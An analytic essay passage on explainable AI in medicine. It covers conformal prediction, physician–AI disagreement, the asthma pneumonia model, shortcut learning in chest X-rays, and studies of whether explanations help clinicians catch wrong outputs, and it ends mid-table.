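Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one, with a guarantee about how often the set includes the right answer. To produce sets that include the right diagnosis 90% of the time, developers take patients with known diagnoses whom they did not use for training. They score each patient as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis, so a high score means the model did badly. With 999 patients, the cut-off is the 900th smallest score. In general, with n patients and a permitted error rate of α, the cut-off is the kth smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded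 up.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.85. For a new patient, the set includes every diagnosis the model gives a probability of at least 15%. If the model gives pneumonia 55%, heart failure 25%, a clot in the lung 12% and everything else 8%, the doctor sees "pneumonia or heart failure". If it gives pneumonia 93%, she sees only pneumonia. From a larger set, she can tell that the data do not clearly favour one diagnosis.

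The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, although a poor model will tend to produce large, unhelpful sets. It requires new patients to come from the same population as the patients used to set the cut-off, so a distribution shift can break it. It is also an average across patients, so it can hold overall while failing for a smaller group. Suppose 1,000 patients include 900 whose sets contain the right diagnosis 92% of the time and 100 whose sets contain it 72% of the time. That makes 828 + 72 = 900 correct sets, or 90%. A doctor treating someone from the smaller group would still see a 90% guarantee. The overall AUROC of the sepsis software at Mass General Brigham did not show a similar gap, which was that the software ranked patients less well among those admitted from the emergency department.

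A system can meet a 90% guarantee and still miss every case of a rare disease. If 5% of patients have sepsis, a system that always answers "no sepsis" is right for 95% of all patients. Developers can avoid this by setting separate cut-offs for patients with and without sepsis, or for different age groups, but they have to choose the groups beforehand and have enough past cases in each. For a 90% guarantee, a group with fewer than nine past cases is too small to set any cut-off, so the set would have to include every possible answer.

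A system can also abstain, giving no output when its confidence is below a chosen level. Suppose it would be wrong for 100 of 1,000 patients. If it abstains on 200 patients, including 68 of the 100 it would get wrong, it is wrong for 32 of the remaining 800. Its accuracy rises from 90% across all patients to 96% among those it assesses. Developers can use data from past patients to choose a confidence level that is likely to keep the error rate among assessed patients below a target, but that rate is also an average over everyone the system assesses.

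The doctor still has to make the 200 decisions on which the system abstained, and these may be difficult for her too. The patients may also have something in common. For example, if Epic's second sepsis model abstained until it had a full blood count, many Michigan patients would have no score before they developed sepsis. Staff would also need to notice the missing score and not mistake it for a low one.

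All these methods can show a doctor that an estimate is uncertain, but not which facts about her patient made it so. The doctor with the 12% estimate would learn that she should be careful without learning that the heart rate was responsible.

### Is a disagreement with a black box irresolvable?

In *Percentages and reasons*, Herrmann, Wabro and Winkler (2024) argue that when a confident AI system contradicts a physician, the physician can face a "rationally irresolvable" situation. They begin by distinguishing first-order from higher-order evidence. Seeing rain is first-order evidence that it is raining, while a friend's report of rain is higher-order evidence, because it indicates that the friend has evidence of his own.

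A physician who disagrees with a colleague can ask for his first-order evidence and argue about it, but a black box gives her only its conclusion and its past success rate. Herrmann and colleagues think she can still resolve the conflict in three cases. If the system is always right, she should follow it. If it is less accurate than she is, she should keep her own view. If the two are equally accurate, she may keep her view after re-examining her evidence. Systems are usually bought because they are more accurate than the physician, but when such a system is still sometimes wrong, the conflict is difficult to resolve.

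The accuracy record gives some guidance when the system and the clinician disagree. Suppose half of all patients have a disease, the system is right 90% of the time and the clinician 80%, and their errors are independent. The system is right and the clinician wrong in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of cases. The reverse happens in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%. The two therefore disagree in 26% of cases, and the system is right in 18 of every 26 disagreements, or 69%.

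If the two tended to err on the same patients, the figure would be higher, because they do not disagree when both are wrong. With these accuracies, the lowest it could be is 67%, if they were never both wrong. On a yes-or-no question, whoever is more accurate overall must be right in most of the disagreements.

The right decision in a particular disagreement also depends on how common the disease is. The table assumes that the system and the clinician are each as accurate for sick patients as for healthy ones, and that their errors are independent within each group.

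| | 50% have the disease | 10% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of disease if the system's result is positive and the clinician's is negative | 69% | 20% |
| Chance of disease if the system's result is negative and the clinician's is positive | 31% | 5% |
| Share of all disagreements in which the system is right | 69% | 69% |

When the disease is less common, the system is wrong in four out of five cases where it gives a positive result and the clinician does not. With a treatment threshold of 10%, she should still treat those patients, because they have a 20% chance of disease. When half of patients have the disease, she should treat whenever she and the system disagree, regardless of which gives the positive result. She can therefore often decide whether to treat without finding out which result is correct.

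### What the record leaves out

Herrmann and colleagues anticipate a comparison of success rates between a system that is right 95% of the time and a physician who is right 85% of the time. They object that the physician can put her own success rate in context but not the system's. She knows whether she is tired, whether the images look unfamiliar and whether the case is a textbook one.

The difficulty of a case can change who is more likely to be right when the clinician and the system disagree. Suppose the clinician who is right 80% of the time overall is right 98% of the time in textbook cases. If the system's accuracy stays at 90%, it will be right in only 16% of their disagreements over such cases. If its accuracy also rises to 98%, each will be right in half of them. She cannot tell from the system's overall accuracy which of these applies. Testers could show her by reporting its accuracy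 separately for cases that clinicians consider easy and hard, which would improve the record without explaining any output.

Herrmann and colleagues doubt that clinicians can judge what is difficult for a system, because AI makes strange errors. One image classifier labelled a dragonfly a manhole cover with 99% probability. *Trustworthy AI* therefore argues that reliability is a weaker justification when the judgement comes from a machine rather than a human expert. In some experiments, people have predicted a classifier's mistakes. But Herrmann and colleagues point out that those people already knew what the pictures showed, whereas a doctor often uses the software because she is unsure.

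That is a good reason to doubt that doctors will recognise strange errors, but the success rate is still useful. Testers count strange errors like any others, so if the test included enough patients like hers, the 10% error rate already includes them. When a doctor cannot tell which cases are hard for the system, its average accuracy on similar patients is the best figure she has.

*When the Algorithm Speaks First* makes the stronger claim that no conclusion about an individual follows from how well a system distinguishes patients in a test population. Taken literally, this would also rule out relying on ordinary blood tests, whose accuracy researchers measure in the same way. A more plausible claim is that the conclusion's reliability depends on how closely the patient resembles the people tested. The paper also notes that a clinician's mistakes are largely unrelated from one patient to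 the next, while a system's can affect a whole subgroup in every hospital that uses it. A doctor whose patient belongs to such a subgroup would need to know the system's accuracy for that subgroup, which researchers may not have measured.

The record also leaves out facts that only the clinician has. Herrmann and colleagues mention a patient's smell, the colour of the skin and eyes, sweating, unusual movements and what the physician feels when she presses on the body. They accept that the system's output can be completely invalid if her diagnosis depends on information she knows the system lacked.

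The effect of such a fact depends on how strong it is. In the clinic where half of patients have the disease, a positive result from the system and a negative judgement from the clinician leave odds of 9 to 4 in favour of disease. Suppose she then notices a sign that is six times as common in healthy patients as in sick ones, which neither she nor the system had taken into account. The odds become 9 to 24, a 27% probability of disease. She now has good reason to think the system is wrong, but she should still treat if her threshold for treatment is 10%. To make this calculation, she needs to know whether the sign was already among the system's inputs, which she could learn from a plain list of them.

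Herrmann and colleagues do not think fuller explanations would solve the problem. They imagine a heat map that marks tissue far from a suspected tumour as evidence for it. A physician could dismiss this as an error, but the system might have found a real connection that doctors do not yet know about. Showing her similar past cases would not settle the question, because the pattern in them might be a coincidence. A human colleague could at least tell her that he was relying on an unfamiliar connection, and they could discuss the evidence for it.

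They add in a footnote that the situation is irresolvable only if the physician cannot gather further evidence that would invalidate the output. If she and the software disagree about a mole, a biopsy will usually settle the matter. The problem therefore arises mainly with outputs that nobody can check in time. Even then, "irresolvable" is too strong if the accuracy record and the treatment threshold clearly support one decision, though she may still lack a way to find out why she and the software disagree.

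Herrmann and colleagues focus mainly on responsibility. They question whether a physician should always bear ultimate responsibility for decisions made with AI, and do not think explanations can always equip her to bear it. One of their examples is software that recommends a stitching pattern during heart valve surgery, when the surgeon has no time to study the reasons for it.

Blackman and Veerapen regard a black-box output as one more opinion for the doctor to weigh. They would judge her by whether her decision process was reasonable, since good decisions can lead to bad outcomes. This standard is sensible, but it doesn't specify how much weight she should give the system's output.

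*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes one way to set the weight, which is to add the clinician's probabilities to the algorithm's and rescale the sums to total 100%. If the clinician gives pneumonia 60%, heart failure 30% and a clot 10%, and the algorithm gives them 20%, 30% and 50%, the combined figures are 40%, 30% and 30%. The clot then becomes likely enough to investigate. But this method gives the clinician and the algorithm equal weight even if one has a much better record.

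Doctors seem able to use advice that conflicts with their own view. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, gave general practitioners (GPs) hypothetical cases and results from a validated cancer risk calculator. On average, the GPs gave their own judgement and the calculator equal weight, and a conflict between the two did not greatly reduce the calculator's influence. *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions* reports that GPs made appropriate decisions in 63% of 3,140 responses before they saw an algorithm's estimate and 68% afterwards. Some of that gain might have come from considering each case a second time.

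### What clinicians say they want

Kuo, Freethy and colleagues (2024), in *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, combined 44 studies with 689 interviewees and another 402 people in focus groups, including patients, clinicians, researchers and healthcare leaders. Participants considered explanations crucial, particularly when a system's results differed from clinicians' judgement. Clinicians were frustrated when they could not find out why, and one asked, "How does it know?"

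Other clinicians cared more about validation than explanation. Some described their own diagnoses as a black box that nobody questions. Many of the studies asked about hypothetical systems, so they are better evidence of what people expect to want than of what they use. In one study of software already in use, separate groups of radiologists assessed lung nodules, breast cancer and bone age. All had accurate tools, but only the lung group engaged with theirs. The researchers concluded that clinicians need explanations before they will engage with a tool, but that explanations alone are not enough.

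Kuo and colleagues also cite a study at an American hospital in which physicians said they would rely on their own judgement if they disagreed with a sepsis system. If the system were more accurate than they were, doing so would lead them to the wrong answer in most disagreements. Relying on their own judgement is easier to defend for sepsis alerts because most of them are false, but a false alert may still be worth a second look at the patient.

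Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, asked seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care about these questions in more detail. They showed them software that predicts up to eight hours ahead when a patient's condition will trigger an alarm. For each of two patients, the participants saw two lists of the three main factors behind the prediction, each produced by a different explanation method. For one patient, only one of the lists had the vital sign that triggered the alarm at the top.

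The mismatch did not bother the participants much, as long as the prediction was right. Six of the 14 said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. One senior nurse would take a warning seriously even if the explanation was "not that great", because staff would still examine the patient and work out the cause. A senior doctor said a plausible explanation would make them rethink. Six participants wanted to know how certain a prediction was or whether it might be biased, and one asked for "shades of confidence".

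Rahman and colleagues conclude that junior clinicians need explanations more often, while senior ones look at them mainly when an output is unexpected or tells them something new. Only two participants raised experience as a reason for needing explanations, so this suggestion still needs testing. The scenarios included only correct predictions, so no participant had to decide whether an explanation justified overruling a prediction that might be wrong.

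## Errors that an accuracy record hides

A clinician who cannot judge a particular output has to rely on the system's average accuracy. Suppose a system is wrong for 50 of 1,000 test patients, which makes it 95% accurate. If the errors are spread evenly, the system is wrong for about five in every 100 patients, whatever group they belong to. But its overall accuracy would also be 95% if all 50 errors fell among the 100 patients on dialysis, and it would then be right for only half of those patients.

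If an AI makes 50 errors among 1,000 patients and all 50 fall in one group of 100, the errors almost certainly have a common cause, such as a misleading pattern in the training data or a badly adjusted scanner. If the errors were scattered at random, any given group of 100 would contain between one and nine of them more than 95% of the time.

Scattered errors have separate causes. A prediction may be wrong for one patient because he died when most people with the same findings survive, and for another because her scan was blurred. An explanation might expose a one-off error, such as an oxygen reading from a sensor that had come off the patient's finger, but the doctor would learn nothing from it about her other patients. When errors share a cause, an explanation of one error may show which feature caused it, and therefore which other patients are at risk of the same error.

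A test can miss some errors altogether because it scores them as correct, as happened with pneumonia patients who had asthma.

### The asthma rule

The model that appeared to show that asthma protects people from severe pneumonia came from an American research project in the mid-1990s, described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). The researchers wanted to predict each pneumonia patient's risk of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones at home. Their most accurate model was a neural network, which had an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

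They also tried a less accurate method that produced readable if-then rules. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the data because these patients had received intensive care.

The researchers assumed that the neural network had also learned that asthma lowered risk. They knew several ways to correct this, such as retraining the network without asthma patients, but they worried because they could not see what else it had learned. If pregnant women had also received especially aggressive treatment, for example, the network might recommend sending them home too. They therefore chose logistic regression for the planned clinical trial. The logistic regression model had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could fix that by changing a single weight.

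Caruana and colleagues later went back to one of the project's datasets, with 46 facts about each of 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom had died. They used a newer kind of interpretable model, which has the form

log-odds of death = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

Each f can be a curve instead of a fixed weight, so the risk can stay flat until age 50 and then climb. Some terms combine two facts, such as age and cancer. Because the model adds the terms, developers can plot each one and remove any that look wrong. If the asthma term were −0.5, for instance, it would lower a 20% risk of death to about 13%.

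On 4,352 test patients, this interpretable model had an AUROC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 and 0.849 for two black-box methods. The old neural network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, so the interpretable model came close to matching it. The differences are small, but they support Rudin's view that interpretable models can compete with black boxes on structured data.

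The new model also contained the asthma pattern and two that the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier and more aggressive care. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Caruana's team say they believe the old neural network had learned similar errors about chest pain and heart disease. Nobody had noticed because the rule-based method produced no rules about either.

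The researchers found a misleading pattern in a readable model and inferred, without looking inside the neural network, that the network had learned it too, since both were trained on the same data. A hospital could do the same today, using an interpretable model to inspect the data and a black box to make the predictions. It could also test the black box directly by entering the same patient twice, with and without asthma, and comparing the two predicted risks, but only if someone already suspected a problem with asthma.

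Repairing the model may lower its measured accuracy. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes an edit that gives asthma patients an average risk, and calls this conservative because their risk should arguably be above average. The edited model would probably do worse on the old test data, in which asthma patients died less often. A hospital that compared the two versions by AUROC alone might well choose the dangerous unedited one.

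### London's reply

London replies that the model correctly estimated patients' risk of death under standard care, which everyone in the data, with or without asthma, had received. People who call the model biased assume that it was supposed to estimate risk before any treatment.

A hospital could use such a model to find groups of patients who do badly despite standard care and might benefit from more. London says nobody should expect the model to show whether extra care would help them, which is a separate question about causes. He thinks the mistake was using the model for a decision its data could not support. He adds that interpretable models can encourage this kind of mistake, because people who see an association may take it for a cause.

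Caruana (2022) agrees with part of this. The plain claim in the talk slides *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* is that whether a model is correct depends on its use. The pneumonia model would be good for a health insurer, but it needs repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions.

*The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) reports the same weakness in other widely used models. British GPs use QRISK3, which estimates a person's ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke, to help decide who should take statins. Its developers did not account for people in their data who started taking statins during those ten years. Someone may therefore appear to be at low risk because similar people started taking statins.

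Van Geloven and colleagues also give examples that support London's warning about interpretable models. Researchers in New Zealand used records from more than 400,000 people to develop equations for the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease. For one woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, the estimated risk is 11%, but it falls to 8% if a doctor changes the medication entry to "no". People usually take the medication because they have had high blood pressure, which raises their risk, and the equations do not include that history, so the drug is probably not harming her. In a British study of more than 17 million adults, a model associated current smoking with a lower risk of death from COVID-19, probably because it also included lung diseases that smoking causes. The researchers warned against reading this as cause and effect, but French policymakers almost excluded smokers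 from measures to protect vulnerable people.

As a remedy, van Geloven and colleagues propose that developers state which treatment decision a model will support and then estimate the patient's risk under each option, such as admission or treatment at home. These estimates require data from randomised trials or statistical methods designed to estimate causal effects. They also point out that a model's predictions can become less reliable once doctors change treatment because of its output, since standard care then differs from what it was when the developers collected the data.

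London is right that the pneumonia model accurately estimated what its data allowed. Data on patients treated in hospital cannot show how they would have done at home, and a careful reader could have objected to the plan on those grounds without seeing any model. But that objection applies to every patient, and the researchers had assumed that anyone at low risk in hospital would also be at low risk at home. The asthma rule showed them a group for whom this assumption was badly wrong.

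London also wants prospective trials, and a trial could have revealed the problem. But by then doctors would have sent asthma patients home, and some might have died. The researchers were choosing a model for such a trial, so inspecting the candidates beforehand protected the people who would have taken part.

This example supports a fairly narrow case for explanations. The researchers needed to see one general rule, once, before anyone used the model, rather than an explanation for each patient. They also noticed the rule only because it contradicted what doctors know about asthma, and they might have missed a misleading rule that sounded plausible.

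### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

A model can also score well by using a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no medical bearing on it. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues studied this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, but in 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from a network in Indiana. The researchers trained neural networks on images from Mount Sinai, the NIH or both, and kept the Indiana images for external validation.

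| Source of training images | AUROC on new images from the same source | AUROC on Indiana images |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The score of 0.931 misleadingly makes the network trained on both sources look much better than the others. When the researchers tested it on each source separately, its AUROC was 0.733 for the NIH and 0.805 for Mount Sinai, about the same as for the networks trained on one source. The combined test was easier because about 92% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others came from the NIH. Ranking patients only by hospital gave an AUROC of 0.861 on the combined test.

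Zech and colleagues trained a neural network to identify the hospital an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right. Removing the markers would not have prevented the network from identifying the hospital, because most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

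To find out whether this affected pneumonia detection, the researchers varied the pneumonia rate at each hospital while keeping the overall rate at 5%. When the two hospitals had equal rates, the AUROC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on the Indiana images. When pneumonia was present in 9.9% of Mount Sinai images and 0.1% of NIH images, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on new images from those hospitals and fell to 0.641 on the Indiana images. Strengthening the shortcut made the network appear better in internal testing but perform worse elsewhere. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia, but the pattern is hard to explain without the shortcut.

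Training and testing at a single hospital does not remove the risk. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with their colours inverted. Zech and colleagues realised this only when they looked through the images.

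During the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams made shortcuts almost inevitable by taking training images of infected patients from one source and images of uninfected patients from another. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) recreated this approach. Its first dataset combined 408 images of COVID-19 patients, mostly from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 NIH images of people without the disease. Any consistent difference between the two sources would predict COVID-19. The second dataset used images from a single region of Spain, but the positive and negative images still came from separate collections.

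Networks trained on the first dataset did well on new images from that dataset but lost half their predictive performance on the Spanish images. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did badly on the first dataset. Simpler models did no better.

DeGrave and colleagues then used heat maps to find out why. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the markers labeling left and right, arrows and the edges of the images. A second method altered X-rays of uninfected people to resemble those of COVID-19 patients. It made the lungs cloudier, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added or removed markers.

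Explanation methods can be wrong, so the researchers tested what they had found. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image raised the estimated odds of COVID-19 for the image that received the marker typical of positive cases. The effect was significantly larger than that of swapping random patches of the same size. This experiment is much better evidence than the heat maps alone, but the researchers used the heat maps to decide what to test.

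DeGrave and colleagues conclude that external validation is not enough and that developers should have to use explanation methods before a system reaches patients. They argue that some shortcuts work in more than one hospital. For example, patient positioning differed between positive and negative cases in both datasets, so a model that relied on it could do well in an external test without detecting the disease.

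Zech and colleagues describe a clearer case. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" also show a tube. A model might learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. It could score well at every hospital that treats the condition this way and still miss the patients in the emergency department who need the diagnosis most, because they do not have a tube yet.

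Both teams used small networks by today's standards and shrank the X-rays to 224 by 224 pixels, so their accuracy figures are a poor guide to current products. But the problem comes largely from how developers collect images, which a newer network does not change. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that shortcuts are not limited to COVID-19 or to particular network designs, and that adding more data may not remove them.

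### Testing without explanations

The main alternative to explanations is to test a system separately on different groups of patients and at different sites. In the dialysis example, this would reveal that the system is 50% accurate for patients on dialysis and 100% accurate for everyone else. It would also reveal that the collapsed-lung model fails when there is no tube. Testers don't need to know how a system works to do this, and they get an error rate, which a heat map can't provide.

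Testers have to decide which groups of patients to check. The 46 facts in the pneumonia data form 1,035 pairs, and the model could fail for patients with some combination of the two facts in any pair. If testers ran one check per pair at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about 52 checks would suggest a problem by chance alone.

Errors are harder to detect in small groups of patients. Suppose the 1,000 test patients include five pregnant women. If the system is wrong half the time for pregnant women, it has about a 19% chance of making no more than one error among the five. If it is wrong only 5% of the time, it has about a 23% chance of making at least one, so a single error would be weak evidence either way.

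An explanation can help testers choose which patient groups to examine. If it shows that a model lowers its estimate for patients with chest pain, testers have a reason to examine that group, even if nobody had thought of it before. The 1990s researchers knew about asthma, but if they had listed groups to test from what they knew, they would probably have left out chest pain.

Testing a model on the right group of patients can still miss an error. The model would have passed a test on the asthma patients because the data did not show how they would have fared without intensive care. Chest pain presents the same difficulty. Even after an explanation draws attention to it, testers have to find out how doctors treated those patients before they can tell whether the pattern is dangerous.

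Developers can also check the data for shortcuts before training a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each detect one kind of difference between images, such as sharpness or contrast. If a network can tell positive from negative cases, a diagnostic model could use that difference as a shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public set of COVID-19 X-rays assembled by computer scientists, but not in three sets curated by medical professionals. It finds only the kinds of shortcut it was designed to detect, so it shares the main limitation of testing by group.

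### Who needs the explanation

Grote distinguishes two problems that are easy to confuse. Auditors need to know whether a model will work in new places, which is hard to judge if they cannot see how it works as a whole. Clinicians need to decide when to overrule the model for a particular patient. An explanation that solves one problem may not help much with the other.

Developers and auditors are usually better placed than clinicians to find a shortcut. If 300 of the 1,000 heat maps they review highlight the corner of the image, they have good reason to investigate, but a clinician who sees one such map might take it for a quirk. Auditors can also swap the markers on images, compare results across hospitals and ask the developers to retrain the model, while the clinician can only disregard the output in front of her. An audit also takes up none of her time with the patient.

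Even an interpretable model can be hard to audit. Caruana and colleagues built a pneumonia model with 56 terms, few enough for an expert to read. They built a second model of the same type to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It used 3,956 facts about each patient and had more than 4,000 terms. They examined only the terms that contributed most to the predictions for three patients. A misleading term that affected only a few patients could easily go unnoticed in a model of that size until one of those patients arrived.

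The clinician also knows things about her patient that an auditor does not. She might notice that the software diagnosed a collapsed lung from a chest tube she had inserted an hour earlier, or that it gave her asthma patient a reassuringly low risk. She can therefore catch errors that an audit missed, as long as she looks at the explanation and recognises what is wrong with it. However, hospitals should not rely on her to find a fault that a developer could have removed.

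If the model misses a collapsed lung because the patient has no chest tube, the clinician may get no warning or explanation. Developers would be more likely to discover that the model depends on tubes if they examined its correct outputs.

### After an error comes to light

When staff discover a wrong output, they need to find out whether it was an isolated mistake. Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 10% chance that its software has a fault that makes it wrong for half of all dialysis patients. Without the fault, it is wrong for 5% of them. An error for a dialysis patient is therefore ten times as likely if the fault exists, so one such error raises the probability of a fault from 10% to about 53%. The chance that the next dialysis patient's output will be wrong rises from about 10% to 29%. If that output is also wrong, the chance of an error for the following dialysis patient is 46%.

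This calculation assumes that the hospital already suspected dialysis. But the patient might also have been elderly and diabetic, and been scanned at night on a portable machine. An explanation could narrow the search. If it showed that a high creatinine level had driven the output, staff could look at other patients whose kidneys do not clear creatinine. If it showed that someone had typed a creatinine of 900 instead of 90, staff would have little reason to worry about the next dialysis patient, and could rerun the software with the correct value to see whether the output changed.

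Knowing the cause also lets the hospital limit its response to the patients affected. In the dialysis example, the hospital could remove all 50 errors by no longer using the software for those 100 patients, and keep using it for the other 900. If staff knew only that the software had made 50 errors, they would have to choose between suspending it for everyone and accepting the risk. The 1990s pneumonia researchers faced a similar choice. They could have corrected how the neural network handled asthma, but they rejected the network because they did not know which other patients it might endanger.

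Safety standards in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) already require a log of known hazards, a documented case that the remaining risks are acceptable, and monitoring after software goes into use. They do not specify how to record what an AI system bases its outputs on. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) proposes adding summaries of the most influential factors to the hazard log and tracking them over time, so that an unexpected change would prompt a review. Gigiu illustrates the idea with a simulated sepsis tool, which does not show that the method would find real faults in time.

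A hospital can investigate only the tools it knows it is using. Imaging Technology News, a trade publication, reported evidence that several hospitals had installed COVID-Net, one of the COVID-19 models that DeGrave and colleagues had called into question. It was unclear whether staff had used it for patients or only for research. DeGrave said there was no full information about where and how such models were being used, though he thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent because doctors normally relied on laboratory tests. Any hospital that had used COVID-Net for diagnosis would have needed a record of its outputs to know which patients to retest.

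## Whether explanations help clinicians catch wrong outputs

An explanation may help a clinician catch an error that the developers missed, but only if it makes her doubt wrong outputs more than right ones. She will follow more of the wrong ones too if explanations make every output more convincing, and reject good advice if they make every output look odd. Researchers have tested which of these happens by comparing clinicians' decisions when they see AI outputs with and without explanations.

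### What to measure

The accuracy of a clinician working with an AI has two parts:

team accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × w

Here a is the AI's accuracy, r is the share of cases the clinician gets right when the AI is right, and w is the share she gets right when the AI is wrong.

Suppose the AI is right 85% of the time. Without explanations, the clinician is right in 90% of the cases the AI gets right (r = 0.90) and 50% of the cases it gets wrong (w = 0.50), so team accuracy is 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.50 = 84%. Now suppose explanations make the outputs more persuasive, which raises r to 0.95 and lowers w to 0.35. Among 2,000 patients, the AI is wrong for 300, and the clinician gets 105 of these right instead of 150. Team accuracy still rises to 86% because she accepts 85 more correct outputs.

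This would look like a success in a study that reported only overall accuracy. But if the AI were right only 75% of the time, the same change in the clinician's behaviour would leave team accuracy unchanged, and at 70%, team accuracy would fall from 78% to 77%. Explanations that helped in a trial could therefore do harm in a hospital where the AI is less accurate. Even when the AI is right 85% of the time, the explanations do more harm than good if following a wrong output is more than about 1.9 times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

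The formula also shows when a clinician improves on the AI alone. She has to correct more of its errors than the number of right answers she spoils:

(1 − a) × w > a × (1 − r)

In the example without explanations, the clinician corrects 150 of the AI's errors but changes 170 of its right answers to wrong ones, so the patients would have done slightly better if she had always followed the AI.

On a yes-or-no question, a clinician who rejects the AI's wrong answer is left with the right one. On an open question, such as what is causing a rash, she may reject the AI's wrong diagnosis and replace it with another wrong one. A low w can therefore mean that she trusted the AI too much or that she could not make the diagnosis herself.

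Few studies measure whether explanations help clinicians catch wrong outputs. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found 34 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' decisions, and 23 of them reported a positive effect. Only six studies measured safety. Two of these reported a positive effect, two a negative effect, one a mixed result and one no effect. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviewed another 20 studies and found that only two showed explanations to the health workers using the system. None tested whether the explanations influenced a decision.

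### Heat maps on biased models

Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations help clinicians notice a faulty model. They asked 457 American hospital clinicians, including doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, to read online descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judge whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The clinicians saw AI predictions, some from standard models and some from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw explanations in the form of heat maps on the chest X-rays.

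| | Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model, prediction only | +2.9 points |
| Standard model, prediction and heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 points |
| Biased model, prediction and heat map | −9.1 points |

When the models were biased, the heat maps improved clinicians' accuracy by 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), which could be due to chance. Even an improvement at the top of that range would have left clinicians about four points less accurate than they were without AI. Some of the heat maps highlighted areas with no bearing on the diagnosis, which should have been a clue that the model was relying on a shortcut. But about two-thirds of the participants had not known that AI models could be systematically biased, and many may therefore not have been looking for shortcuts.

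An average can also hide differences between clinicians. Nicolson and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked sonographers to estimate the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days without AI and 15.7 days with the model's prediction. Adding explanations based on example images reduced it to 14.3 days, but this further improvement was not statistically significant. Some participants did worse with the explanations than with the prediction alone.

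### Skin diagnosis by physicians and lay people

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of presenting an AI's diagnosis of a skin photograph. Nature Medicine published the study in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis*. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence, while others also saw a heat map, three similar images or an explanation written by GPT-4V, a language model.

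In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training decided whether moles were melanomas or harmless. Each saw 12 images, and the AI was right about ten of them. The participants were right 69.7% of the time without AI and 75.8% with it. The table shows how much the AI changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

| What lay people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All images |
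|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Prediction and heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Prediction and similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Prediction and written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

In the worked example, written explanations produced the largest overall gain and also the largest loss when the AI was wrong. The gap between the two was 11.3 points wider with written explanations than with the prediction alone (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 21.6). On these figures, written explanations would still give higher overall accuracy than the prediction alone if the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. But they would also make a person whose melanoma the AI had labelled harmless more likely to believe the label.

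Lay people also struggled to tell good explanations from bad ones. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for quality, and when the AI was right, low-quality written explanations raised accuracy by 9 to 11 points more than low-quality versions of the other two kinds. The text seldom described features absent from the image. More often it applied a real warning sign to an ambiguous case, such as by noting that the two halves of a harmless mole did not match.

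In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph without a list to choose from. The photographs mainly showed four conditions that doctors often misdiagnose, and the AI was right for about 79% of the photographs.

| | Right diagnosis listed first | Right diagnosis among the three listed |
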